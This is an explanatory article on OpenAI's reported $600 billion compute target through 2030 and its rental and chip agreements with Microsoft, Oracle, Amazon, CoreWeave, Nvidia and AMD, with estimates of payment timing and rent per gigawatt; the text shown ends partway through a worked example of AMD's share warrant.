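# OpenAI's $600 billion compute target and its earlier infrastructure commitments

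## The February 2026 report and the terms needed to read it

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Its biggest cost is using the very large numbers of specialized chips it needs to develop its models and run them for users. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. On 20 February 2026 CNBC, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030.

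### Three news stories on one day

CNBC first reported the $600 billion target, citing several unnamed sources. Reuters confirmed the total the same day with a single source. Its report by Babu and Rooprai, *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says*, said OpenAI was targeting "roughly $600 billion in total compute spend through 2030". Bloomberg also relied on one person, who asked for anonymity because the matter was private. Its report by Ghaffary (2026), *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, said OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion "by 2030". OpenAI published no document containing the figure.

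The three newsrooms may have talked to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be. One of the accompanying figures, CNBC's $13.1 billion for OpenAI's 2025 revenue, closely matches the $13.07 billion in the company's audited accounts, which leaked in June 2026. The independent journalist Ed Zitron obtained those accounts and reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the Financial Times verified them.

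OpenAI also told investors to expect more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, split almost evenly between consumers and businesses. Bloomberg's wording makes clear that this figure is for one year. Reuters, repeating CNBC, called it "total revenue by 2030", which could be misread as a sum over several years. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) gave an earlier forecast of about $200 billion of annual revenue by 2030. Revenue would have to grow about 85% a year to go from $13.07 billion to $280 billion in five years.

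The $600 billion, by contrast, covers several years, and neither Reuters nor Bloomberg said which year it starts from. If it starts from 2026, the average is $120 billion a year, about seven times the $17.2 billion that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier, charged it in 2025. If it starts from 2025, the average is $100 billion a year, still almost six times that charge.

OpenAI was giving investors these numbers because it was asking them for money. It was close to finishing the first part of a funding round of more than $100 billion, and Nvidia, the chip designer, was expected to contribute. The round closed at $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares on the stock market, at a value that Reuters put at up to $1 trillion. It filed the first papers confidentially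 in June (*OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as rivals race to market*, The Irish Times, 2026). OpenAI therefore had a reason to show that it could afford its spending plans, and CNBC reported that it was tying the new total more directly to expected revenue.

### "Spent" and "burned"

Reuters wrote that OpenAI "spent" $8 billion in 2025, under a target of $9 billion, while CNBC wrote that it "burned through" $8 billion. Spending is all the money a company pays out. Cash burn is how much more cash a company pays out than it takes in over a period, so a company that takes in $13 billion and pays out $21 billion has spent $21 billion and burned $8 billion.

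CNBC's verb fits the other evidence, and Reuters' "spent" does not. If OpenAI had spent only $8 billion against $13 billion of revenue, it would have made about $5 billion, but the leaked accounts show heavy losses. They put total costs and expenses at $34 billion, including $19.18 billion for research and development. The $8 billion cannot be the bill for computing alone either, because Microsoft's charges were more than twice as large. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment on leaked numbers, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of four for "spent" to be correct.

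The $9 billion target supports the same conclusion. According to Smith, documents that OpenAI gave investors in the summer of 2025 forecast roughly $22 billion of spending that year against $13 billion of sales, a gap of $9 billion. In September 2025 the technology news site The Information reported a forecast of more than $8 billion in cash burn for the year, a figure repeated in The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. *OpenAI’s First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, reports that actual burn in the first six months was $2.5 billion. A total of $8 billion would mean about $5.5 billion in the second half, which is plausible because OpenAI's costs were climbing.

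Several other figures for 2025 are in circulation and are easy to confuse. Every row of this table except the last comes from the leaked accounts.

| Measure for 2025 | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.07 billion | Sales |
| Total costs and expenses | $34 billion | All operating costs, whether or not OpenAI paid them in cash |
| Operating loss | $20.92 billion | Costs and expenses minus revenue |
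| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | $38.53 billion | The operating loss plus financial items, less the share of losses assigned to other holders |
| Cash burn | About $8 billion | Cash out minus cash in, as CNBC worded it |

OpenAI's operating loss of nearly $21 billion was larger than its cash burn of $8 billion because accountants record many costs that take no cash at the time, such as shares given to employees and unpaid bills. At the end of 2025, OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion. The net loss was larger than the operating loss because OpenAI changed its corporate structure that year, and the rising value of investors' convertible stakes produced a huge non-cash charge.

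People familiar with the accounts told the Financial Times that the loss was about $8 billion excluding that charge, stock pay, Microsoft computing credits and other non-cash items, according to 赵 in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*. TechSpot gave the same figure but attributed the whole difference to the one-time charge. That cannot be right, because the operating loss excludes the charge and is still $20.92 billion, so the other excluded items must be large. This adjusted loss is not defined exactly as cash burn is, but the two figures are close enough to support CNBC's reading.

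Like Reuters, Bloomberg made this slip in a September 2025 story carried by Fortune (2025). The story described a forecast of $115 billion through 2029 as OpenAI's "spending", but Smith and The Decoder both treat the figure as cash burn.

The distinction matters because the $600 billion is spending, before subtracting any revenue. Investors have to supply only the part of OpenAI's total costs that its revenue and other income don't cover. Compute spending can also rise while cash burn falls. For example, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that by July 2026 OpenAI had raised its compute forecast to $856 billion while its projected cash burn fell to $278 billion. The Information's February 2026 story on OpenAI's forecasts also reported the two separately, giving a rise in expected cash burn and $665 billion for running and training AI.

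### Compute, and why OpenAI rents it

"Compute" is the industry's term for processing capacity. It includes the chips that do the calculations and everything that keeps them working, including servers, network cables, cooling, buildings and electricity. A company can buy compute or rent it. Buying counts as capital expenditure, meaning money spent on lasting assets. Renting is a running cost, and the assets still belong to the provider, usually a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle that owns data centers and sells access to them.

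OpenAI mostly rents its computing capacity. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that the company had no debt and only $46 million of capital expenditure in a quarter. At that rate, a year's capital expenditure would be $184 million, about 1% of what Microsoft charged OpenAI in 2025.

Renting appeals to a company that loses money because somebody else raises the cash for the land, buildings and chips, often years before the first customer uses them. OpenAI pays as the capacity becomes available. But the rent has to cover the landlord's financing costs and profit, and OpenAI depends on other companies' construction schedules. In September 2025, according to Fortune, OpenAI was developing its own server chips and facilities to control its cloud rental costs.

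The $600 billion is therefore mostly a forecast of rent, not the value of data centers that OpenAI would own in 2030 or the cost of building the data centers, which falls mainly on the landlords. Adding a site's construction cost to the rent OpenAI will pay for it would count much of the same money twice.

Announcements of new data centers often give their size in gigawatts instead of dollars. A gigawatt is one billion watts, and it measures the rate at which a site uses electricity rather than the total it uses over a year. Developers use this measure because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run, and because a site's power connection stays the same when newer chips replace old ones. Altman's $1.4 trillion figure corresponded to about 30 gigawatts, which Reuters compared to the needs of roughly 25 million American homes.

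The cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity depends on which chips are used and on whether the estimate includes them or covers only the building and its power supply. A planned gigawatt may also be years away from operating.

### Training and inference

OpenAI uses compute for training and inference. In training, engineers develop a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, step by step, until its answers improve. Many sources also count the experiments that researchers run along the way, including those that lead to no product. Inference is the use of a finished model to respond to people's queries, as a Reuters commentary (2025) explained. Every question typed into ChatGPT requires some inference.

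OpenAI decides how much training to do and pays for it before the resulting model earns anything, while inference costs rise with use, including use by people who pay nothing. When the research group Epoch AI calculates gross profit, it treats inference as the direct cost of running a model. In its example, $6 billion of revenue and $4 billion of inference leave a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of around 30%, compared with 70% to 80% at a typical software business. That margin excludes training, so a model can earn a healthy gross profit while the company that developed it loses money overall.

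OpenAI reports to investors an "adjusted gross margin", which it defines as the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. This margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 as inference costs quadrupled, according to The Decoder. Reuters' phrase "total compute spend" suggests that the $600 billion covers both training and inference, though the story gave no breakdown.

### Forecasts, purchase commitments and letters of intent

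The February target is a forecast of what OpenAI would spend. A company can revise a forecast without breaking a contract, and OpenAI revised this one within five months. Investors may feel misled by a large revision, but suppliers cannot sue for the difference.

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy goods or services in the future. OpenAI makes one if it agrees to buy a set amount of computing capacity from a cloud company each year for five years, and backing out would normally cost it money. Companies disclose these commitments in the notes to their accounts but do not record them as debt, because the supplier has not yet delivered anything they owe payment for. OpenAI could therefore have no debt, as Dina reported, and still be bound to make very large payments in later years.

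A letter of intent is a document in which two parties state that they plan to make a deal. It usually doesn't oblige them to complete the deal, although some clauses, such as those on confidentiality, may be binding. Companies can announce a project worth tens of billions of dollars after signing only a letter of intent, then shrink or drop the project if they fail to agree on a contract.

News coverage tends to call all of this a "commitment". Bloomberg wrote in February that OpenAI had previously "committed to spend more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure". Reuters wrote that it had "committed to spending" the same sum to develop 30 gigawatts, and Smith wrote of commitments in deals with cloud and chip companies. None of the three separated signed purchase contracts from looser agreements, so readers can't tell from the word alone how much OpenAI would have to pay if it backed out.

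The February stories were also loose about how $600 billion through 2030 relates to the earlier $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC described the $600 billion as a lower number with a "more defined timeline". "Lower" implies that both numbers measure the same thing and that OpenAI had reduced it. But the totals could also differ because they cover different periods, since eight years from late 2025 run to about 2033, well past the end of the new forecast. Bloomberg wrote of what OpenAI had "previously said" and what it was "now telling investors", as if the second figure replaced the first, but it used the word "infrastructure" only for the larger one. Reuters gave both totals several paragraphs apart and did not compare them.

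## Contracts to rent computing capacity: Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave

OpenAI's rental contracts with cloud companies come closest to purchase commitments among its infrastructure deals, because each one puts a dollar amount on a service that OpenAI has agreed to buy. Between March 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI signed such contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specializes in AI. Their combined face value is about $710 billion, which is more than the February target of $600 billion, but the target covers spending only through 2030 and some of the contracts run later. The companies have announced totals more often than payment dates, so the amount due by 2030 is partly an estimate.

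### Microsoft: $250 billion without a published schedule

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019 and owns about a quarter of it. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement between the companies, under which OpenAI had "contracted to purchase an incremental $250B of Azure services". The $250 billion is in addition to what OpenAI had already agreed to buy from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI called the agreement "definitive", which usually means a final contract rather than a letter of intent. The announcement did not give the purchase's duration, yearly schedule or capacity in gigawatts, and did not mention a right to cancel.

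The same agreement ended Microsoft's right of first refusal, which had given it the first chance to supply computing capacity that OpenAI needed. OpenAI had signed with CoreWeave and Oracle while Microsoft still held that right, so the right did not completely bar OpenAI from using other suppliers. OpenAI announced its Amazon contract six days after the right ended.

Like other listed companies, Microsoft publishes the value of the contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled, formally called remaining performance obligation and usually known to investors as backlog. On its January 2026 earnings call, quoted by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, Microsoft said that about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog came from OpenAI. That is about $281 billion, so OpenAI still had roughly $31 billion of older Azure purchases to make in addition to the new $250 billion.

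American accounting rules generally exclude a purchase from the seller's backlog if the customer can cancel it without a substantial penalty. Microsoft included the OpenAI purchase in its backlog, so canceling it would probably be expensive for OpenAI.

The timing of the payments takes more work. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* puts the backlog at $392 billion at the end of September 2025, a month before the new agreement, and Microsoft told investors at the time that its average duration was two years. By the end of December the backlog had reached $625 billion, with an average of two and a half years. One very large, long contract would have that effect. If the other $375 billion still averaged two years, the new OpenAI purchase must have averaged about 3.25 years:

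($375 billion × 2 years) + ($250 billion × 3.25 years) = $625 billion × 2.5 years

"Average duration" could mean the average time until contracts end or the average wait until Microsoft earns the money. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, suggests the second. In June 2026 the backlog had an average duration of about 2.3 years, and Microsoft expected to earn about 30% of it within 12 months. If contracts had 2.3 years left on average and customers used them at a steady rate, Microsoft would earn at least 43% within 12 months. This isn't conclusive, because the share could also be 30% if customers planned to do most of their spending in the later years of their contracts.

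If the average wait is 3.25 years and OpenAI spends the $250 billion evenly from January 2026, the purchases would run for twice the average wait, until the middle of 2032. About $192 billion would fall due by the end of 2030 and $58 billion later. If spending instead starts near zero and climbs steadily, the average dollar is spent two-thirds of the way through the contract. The contract would then last a little under five years, and OpenAI would pay all of it by the end of 2030. If "duration" means the time until contracts end, OpenAI would finish in early 2029.

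A rising schedule is more realistic than an even one. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and at that rate the $250 billion would last more than ten years. The $24.1 billion overstates OpenAI's cloud bill, because it includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's revenue is a fair guide to when OpenAI pays, because OpenAI owed Microsoft only $6.0 billion at the end of June, about three months of charges.

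This estimate is still rough. Microsoft rounds its averages, and an error of 0.1 years in each could change the result by up to 0.4 years. Other customers also signed new contracts and used up old ones during the same quarter.

Microsoft and OpenAI have since changed other parts of their relationship. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced its larger Amazon contract, Microsoft (2026) published a joint statement saying that the day's news did not change the two companies' existing terms. They amended their agreement in late April. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would remain its primary cloud partner, but that OpenAI could now offer all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, now subject to a total cap. CNBC put that share at 20%, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026).

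The amendment appears to have left the $250 billion purchase in place. SiliconANGLE still cited it when reporting the new terms. Microsoft's backlog also rose from $627 billion at the end of March to $678 billion at the end of June. If Microsoft had released OpenAI from a large part of the purchase, the backlog would have fallen unless other customers had made up the difference.

### Oracle: $300 billion from 2027

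Oracle, a business software company with a fast-growing cloud division, has the largest of the four contracts with OpenAI. In *OpenAI’s Spending Spree is Reordering the Cloud Market*, Efrati wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed two months earlier to rent 4.5 gigawatts from Oracle. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI would pay $300 billion over five years starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, as TechSpot noted, at a time when OpenAI's annual revenue was about $10 billion.

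SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the $300 billion agreement on 10 September. It gives the capacity as 4.5 gigawatts and describes the contract as part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $300B to Oracle in Risky Cloud Pact* says OpenAI accounts for most of the $317 billion in new business that Oracle had just booked. TechRepublic attributes this to Oracle, but Efrati wrote that Oracle did not identify the customers, so the claim about OpenAI's share may have come from the Journal's sources.

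The payment dates are less certain than the price. TechRepublic reported that Oracle's revenue from the contract would grow as more sites opened, so OpenAI would pay less than $60 billion a year at first and more later. Efrati's account suggests faster payment. Oracle expected its new contracts to bring in more than $300 billion of extra revenue within five years of September 2025, but payments of $60 billion a year from January 2027 would bring in only about $220 billion by September 2030. Other customers could make up some of the difference, but not much if OpenAI accounts for most of the new business.

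OpenAI was using some of Oracle's capacity before 2027. Oracle said in a post on 20 November 2026 that its campus in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete and that OpenAI's Astra-6 model was trained there (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). OpenAI has therefore probably paid Oracle some rent already, though perhaps under a separate arrangement.

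Oracle wrote the post to assure investors that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract. Oracle mentioned no change in the contract's price or length. It also said that Shackelford, its next gigawatt-scale campus, had all its permits and was on track to hand over racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in the coming weeks. That timetable is consistent with much larger payments in 2027.

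### Rent per gigawatt-year

Because the Oracle contract has a price, a length and a capacity, it allows a simple calculation of what OpenAI pays to rent one gigawatt for one year:

$60 billion a year ÷ 4.5 gigawatts = $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year

OpenAI's entire 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion would not quite have covered one gigawatt for one year at that price.

Electricity can account for only a small part of the rent. A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so the rent comes to about $1.52 per kilowatt-hour, many times what American businesses pay for power. The rest has to cover equipment, buildings, staff, and Oracle's financing costs and profit. Oracle mentioned the handover of Nvidia racks at Shackelford, which suggests that the rent covers the chips. It probably also covers electricity, as cloud prices normally do.

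The calculation assumes that OpenAI has all 4.5 gigawatts from the first day. If the sites opened in stages, with capacity growing in equal steps from 0.9 gigawatts in 2027 to 4.5 gigawatts in 2031, OpenAI would receive 13.5 gigawatt-years instead of 22.5. It would then pay $22.2 billion per gigawatt-year for the same $300 billion total. Each site might instead have its own five-year term that starts when it opens. The rent would then still be $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year, but payments would continue past 2031.

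At Oracle's rate of $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year, the $250 billion Azure purchase would cover nearly 19 gigawatt-years, or about 2.9 gigawatts for six and a half years. Microsoft's real prices may be quite different, since some of its data centers and chips are older and OpenAI buys a range of Azure services.

### Amazon: from $38 billion to $138 billion

OpenAI announced its first large contract with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, on 3 November 2025. OpenAI described it as a $38 billion commitment over seven years and said it would start using Amazon's capacity immediately. The contract covers hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, with an option to add tens of millions of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that all the planned capacity was due online by the end of 2026, with room to expand from 2027.

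The $38 billion appears to be a minimum. Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025) describes a commitment to spend "at least" that much, and the companies expected the arrangement to keep growing over the seven years. The minimum averages $5.4 billion a year, less than a tenth of the average annual payment to Oracle.

On 27 February 2026, one week after the news of the February target, OpenAI (2026) announced that the two companies were expanding this agreement "by $100 billion over 8 years", to a total of $138 billion. As part of the expansion, OpenAI committed to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The commitment covers the Trainium3 and Trainium4 generations, and deliveries of Trainium4 should begin in 2027.

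It is unclear whether the eight years apply only to the extra $100 billion or also replace the original seven-year term. If the whole $138 billion ran for eight years from February 2026, with even payments, OpenAI would pay only about $5 billion less by the end of 2030.

The February target may already have included the expansion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI on the same day as the expansion, and companies rarely negotiate deals of that size in a week, so OpenAI probably knew roughly what it would buy from Amazon when it gave investors the $600 billion forecast. Amazon was to invest $15 billion first and the other $35 billion once OpenAI had met certain conditions. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned no such conditions on its purchase from Amazon and no right to cancel it.

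If the extra $100 billion pays only for the 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, the rent is $6.25 billion per gigawatt-year, less than half of Oracle's. Part of the gap exists because Amazon has eight years to recover the cost of its equipment and Oracle has five. But Amazon is still cheaper over the full term, at $50 billion per gigawatt against $67 billion for Oracle. A likely reason is that Amazon uses its own chips, so it doesn't have to pay Nvidia's profit margin. OpenAI said the agreement lowered its costs.

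The real gap may be smaller. Trainium4 deliveries start only in 2027, so OpenAI is unlikely to have the full 2 gigawatts for all eight years, which would raise the effective rent for the capacity it receives. But the $100 billion may also pay for services besides Trainium, which would make the chips even cheaper.

OpenAI tied the Trainium capacity partly to products it will offer through Amazon, including Frontier, a service that lets companies build and manage teams of AI agents. Some of the new spending should therefore bring in revenue from Amazon's customers, but OpenAI committed to the capacity before knowing how many of them would buy these products.

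### CoreWeave: a ceiling of $22.4 billion

CoreWeave's contracts are the oldest and by far the smallest. CoreWeave (2025) announced an initial agreement worth up to $11.9 billion in March 2025, then expansions worth up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion on 25 September. They total about $22.4 billion, or 3% of the face value of all the contracts. CoreWeave said the September expansion would be used to train OpenAI's most advanced next-generation models.

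Because each amount is stated as "up to", OpenAI could pay CoreWeave less than the full $22.4 billion, for example if CoreWeave delivered less capacity than planned. Adding the $22.4 billion to Amazon's $38 billion combines a maximum with a minimum. At Oracle's rent, the full $22.4 billion would pay for only about 1.7 gigawatt-years.

### Payments before and after the end of 2030

The table below splits each contract's value at the end of 2030, when the period covered by the February target ends. Only the Oracle row uses a reported start date and annual average. The Microsoft row uses the backlog estimate, and the Amazon rows spread each amount evenly over its term. The CoreWeave row assumes that OpenAI pays the full ceiling by the end of 2030. If OpenAI pays less by then, the total would be lower by at most $22.4 billion.

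| Contract | Total | Due by end of 2030 | Due later | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion | $192–250 billion | $0–58 billion | Average wait of 3.25 years from the end of 2025; even payments give the lower figure for 2030, steadily rising ones the higher |
| Oracle | $300 billion | $240 billion | $60 billion | $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031 |
| Amazon, original contract | $38 billion | $28 billion | $10 billion | Even payments over seven years from November 2025 |
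| Amazon, expansion | $100 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | Even payments over eight years from the end of February 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Up to $22.4 billion | None | Full ceiling, all paid by the end of 2030 |
| Total | About $710 billion | About $542–600 billion | About $110–168 billion | |

The timing of OpenAI's payments to Oracle could change the total most. On the table's assumption, a fifth of the contract falls due after 2030. If payments instead rise by $20 billion a year, from $20 billion in 2027 to $100 billion in 2031, a third falls due after 2030 and the amount due by the end of that year drops to $200 billion. If OpenAI pays only for capacity Oracle has delivered, construction delays would push still more into later years.

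On these assumptions, the four suppliers would take up nearly all of February's $600 billion target. At most about $58 billion would be left for everyone else, and the older Azure purchases, which the table leaves out, could take about half of that. Slower payments to Oracle would free another $40 billion. Without the Amazon expansion, which OpenAI announced after the target became public, the amount due by the end of 2030 would be $482 billion to $540 billion.

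## Chip agreements and data-center sites: Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras and Stargate

OpenAI's other infrastructure deals are harder to value than its cloud contracts because most are sized in gigawatts and have no price. Over three weeks in September and October 2025, OpenAI announced plans for 26 gigawatts of systems using chips from Nvidia, its rival AMD, and Broadcom, which helps other companies design their own chips. OpenAI was also nine months into Stargate, a data-center program with a $500 billion budget. Some of these plans became contracts, but OpenAI and its partners have replaced or dropped others.

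### Why the deals have no price

The 2025 agreements run for several years and cover chips that the suppliers had not finished designing. The two sides therefore could not list models, quantities and prices, as an ordinary chip order does, but they could agree on how much power the equipment would use.

OpenAI also often rents chips that cloud companies have bought. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December 2025 that OpenAI's purchases reached Nvidia through cloud partners such as Microsoft and Oracle, according to *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (Roytburg, 2025).

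Putting a dollar value on a deal requires multiplying its gigawatts by an estimated cost per gigawatt. Nvidia's investor materials put total spending at about $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, according to Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. Most of that goes to the chip supplier. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an August 2026 company post, Nvidia estimates that 4.25 gigawatts of capacity would hold about 1.5 million of its processors and bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue.

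| Basis of the estimate | What the money covers | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investor materials, August 2026 | All spending | $50–60 billion |
| Stargate plan, January 2025: $500 billion for 10 GW | All spending | $50 billion |
| Nvidia's estimate for 4.25 GW in Ohio: $150–200 billion | Nvidia equipment | $35–47 billion |
| Nvidia's estimate through 2030: $600 billion for about 16 GW | Nvidia equipment | $37.5 billion |
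| Georgia project, July 2026: over $30 billion for 3.2 GW | Probably the buildings and power supply | Over $9.4 billion |

The Georgia figure is so much lower that it almost certainly excludes the chips. Comparing it directly with Stargate's $500 billion would give the false impression that data centers had become five times cheaper.

These are all costs of building and equipping a site, whereas OpenAI's rent to Oracle comes to about $67 billion per gigawatt over five years. The rent is slightly more than Nvidia's estimate of the full cost, which makes sense if Oracle wants to recover most of its investment within the contract.

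At $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, a 10-gigawatt plan would cost $500 billion to $600 billion, and AMD's 6 gigawatts would cost $300 billion to $360 billion. The actual AMD cost may be lower because the estimate assumes Nvidia's prices.

Companies also differ in which power they count when they report gigawatts. In Ohio, Nvidia (2026) expects at least 10 gigawatts of new power generation to support 8 gigawatts of "IT" capacity, the power that reaches the computers. Cooling and other equipment use some of the rest. Reports could therefore list the same campus as 8 or 10 gigawatts.

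### Nvidia: a letter of intent and its replacement

On 22 September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with Nvidia to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. The companies planned to deploy the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform.

Spread evenly, Nvidia's investment would have been $10 billion per gigawatt, or between a sixth and a fifth of the full cost. OpenAI and its landlords would have had to cover the other $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia would have received OpenAI shares in return, so the deal would have raised money for OpenAI without making the chips cheaper.

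The two companies did not turn the letter into a contract that year. Kress told investors on 2 December that they "still haven't completed a definitive agreement". Roytburg reports that analysts had estimated the deal could bring Nvidia up to $500 billion in revenue, but Nvidia had left it out of its sales outlook for 2025 and 2026. Nvidia also warned in a regulatory filing that it might not complete the investment on the expected terms, or at all.

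Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further two months later, telling reporters in Taipei, "It was never a commitment," as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion and that Nvidia would consider each funding round separately. This fits the September wording, in which Nvidia only "intends" to invest.

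On 19 February 2026, the day before the $600 billion compute target became public, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was close to investing $30 billion in OpenAI in place of a larger long-term deal. Reuters relayed the report in *Nvidia $30 Billion OpenAI Investment to Replace Larger Long-Term Deal* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. OpenAI confirmed the $30 billion on 27 February as part of its funding round. It also said it would use 5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin capacity, 3 for inference and 2 for training.

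Nvidia's accounts suggest that it has since paid. Its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026) shows that it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to 26 July 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The report does not list OpenAI separately, but few of Nvidia's other announced investments were large enough to explain the increase.

OpenAI thus got less money from Nvidia than planned in the letter, but it no longer had to wait for each gigawatt to open. It still planned to use Nvidia's chips, and by August it planned more Nvidia capacity than it had in the letter.

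### The 16-gigawatt figure and the Ohio campus

News coverage in August 2026 mentioned a 16-gigawatt arrangement between OpenAI and Nvidia. The figure comes from Nvidia's post and is a total across many sites. Nvidia put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030, rising to about 16 if Nvidia used its option to extend support for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which it has not yet done.

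The 12 gigawatts appear to include the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio, leaving nearly 8 elsewhere. Nvidia did not list the other sites. Much of that capacity is probably in data centers that OpenAI rents from Oracle, Microsoft and others, so adding the full 12 gigawatts to the cloud contracts would count some of it twice.

Nvidia valued the opportunity at "roughly $600 billion of NVIDIA compute through 2030". This figure matches OpenAI's February target by coincidence. Nvidia's figure is what it might earn from selling equipment, often to OpenAI's landlords, while the February target is what OpenAI expected to pay all its suppliers, mostly in rent. By August, OpenAI had also raised its forecast well above $600 billion.

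The Ohio campus, PORTS-Pike, is the largest site in OpenAI's plans and occupies the area around a former uranium enrichment plant. OpenAI agreed on 17 August to take about 8 gigawatts there under a 20-year lease (OpenAI, 2026). The developer, SB Energy, is majority-owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, according to *Nvidia, SB Energy Announce Massive Ohio Data Center for OpenAI* (Curry, 2026). Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guaranteeing part of OpenAI's obligations on the first 4.25 gigawatts. In return, the site will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively.

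The lease probably doesn't include the chips. OpenAI wrote that SB Energy would build, own and operate the data center. Nvidia wrote that OpenAI would build and operate the "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data center equipped with its systems. Both statements can be true if SB Energy provides the land, buildings and power while OpenAI arranges the computers. OpenAI or a financing partner would then need another $150 billion to $200 billion to equip the first 4.25 gigawatts, and would have to spend more whenever it replaced the chips during the 20-year lease.

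Little of the rent will fall due by the end of 2030. OpenAI starts paying only when completed capacity becomes available, and it expects the first 0.8 gigawatts in 2028. Nvidia's guarantees take effect as data centers open between 2028 and 2030, which suggests that the first 4.25 gigawatts should be ready by 2030. OpenAI expects construction to continue through 2032. Nvidia's $600 billion estimate assumes that it sells equipment for all 16 gigawatts by 2030, which it could not do if the remaining 3.75 gigawatts open in 2031 and 2032. At the same price per gigawatt, equipment for 12 gigawatts would bring Nvidia $450 billion.

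The later phases also depend on power stations that SB Energy has not built. OpenAI said development requires infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, the long-term plan includes 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, but the developer is now seeking approval for a plant of only about 2 gigawatts. It hopes to start building the plant in early 2027 and operating it in the third quarter of 2028. The campus also needs a new, roughly 50-mile transmission line, which Ohio regulators had not yet approved. In July the state's environmental agency found a water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information.

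The first 0.8 gigawatts can mostly use existing electrical infrastructure, so they are much more likely to arrive on time than the other 7.2.

### AMD: a discount paid in shares

AMD and OpenAI announced an agreement for 6 gigawatts of AMD chips on 6 October 2025, two weeks after the Nvidia letter of intent. Frontier Enterprise's *OpenAI to Deploy 6GW of AMD GPUs* calls it a "definitive agreement", so it had a firmer legal basis than the letter. The agreement starts with AMD's MI450 chips and extends to later generations. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026.

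As part of the deal, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at a fixed price. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that the price was one cent per share.

OpenAI's warrant vests, or becomes usable, in stages. The first stage comes with the first gigawatt, and later ones follow as purchases rise to 6 gigawatts. OpenAI also has to reach technical and commercial milestones, and AMD's share price has to hit certain targets, the highest of which is $600.

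The warrant lowers the effective price of the chips because OpenAI can sell the shares for far more than it pays for them. AMD and OpenAI have not published a price for the chips, so the example below assumes $30 billion per gigawatt, a little less than Nvidia's equipment costs. It also assumes that the same number of shares vests with each gigawatt and that OpenAI has met all the conditions for the first stage.

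1. OpenAI or its cloud provider pays AMD $30 billion for the first gigawatt.
2. OpenAI gains the right to buy 26.7 million AMD shares, a sixth of the total.
3. OpenAI buys them for one cent each, or about $267,000 altogether.
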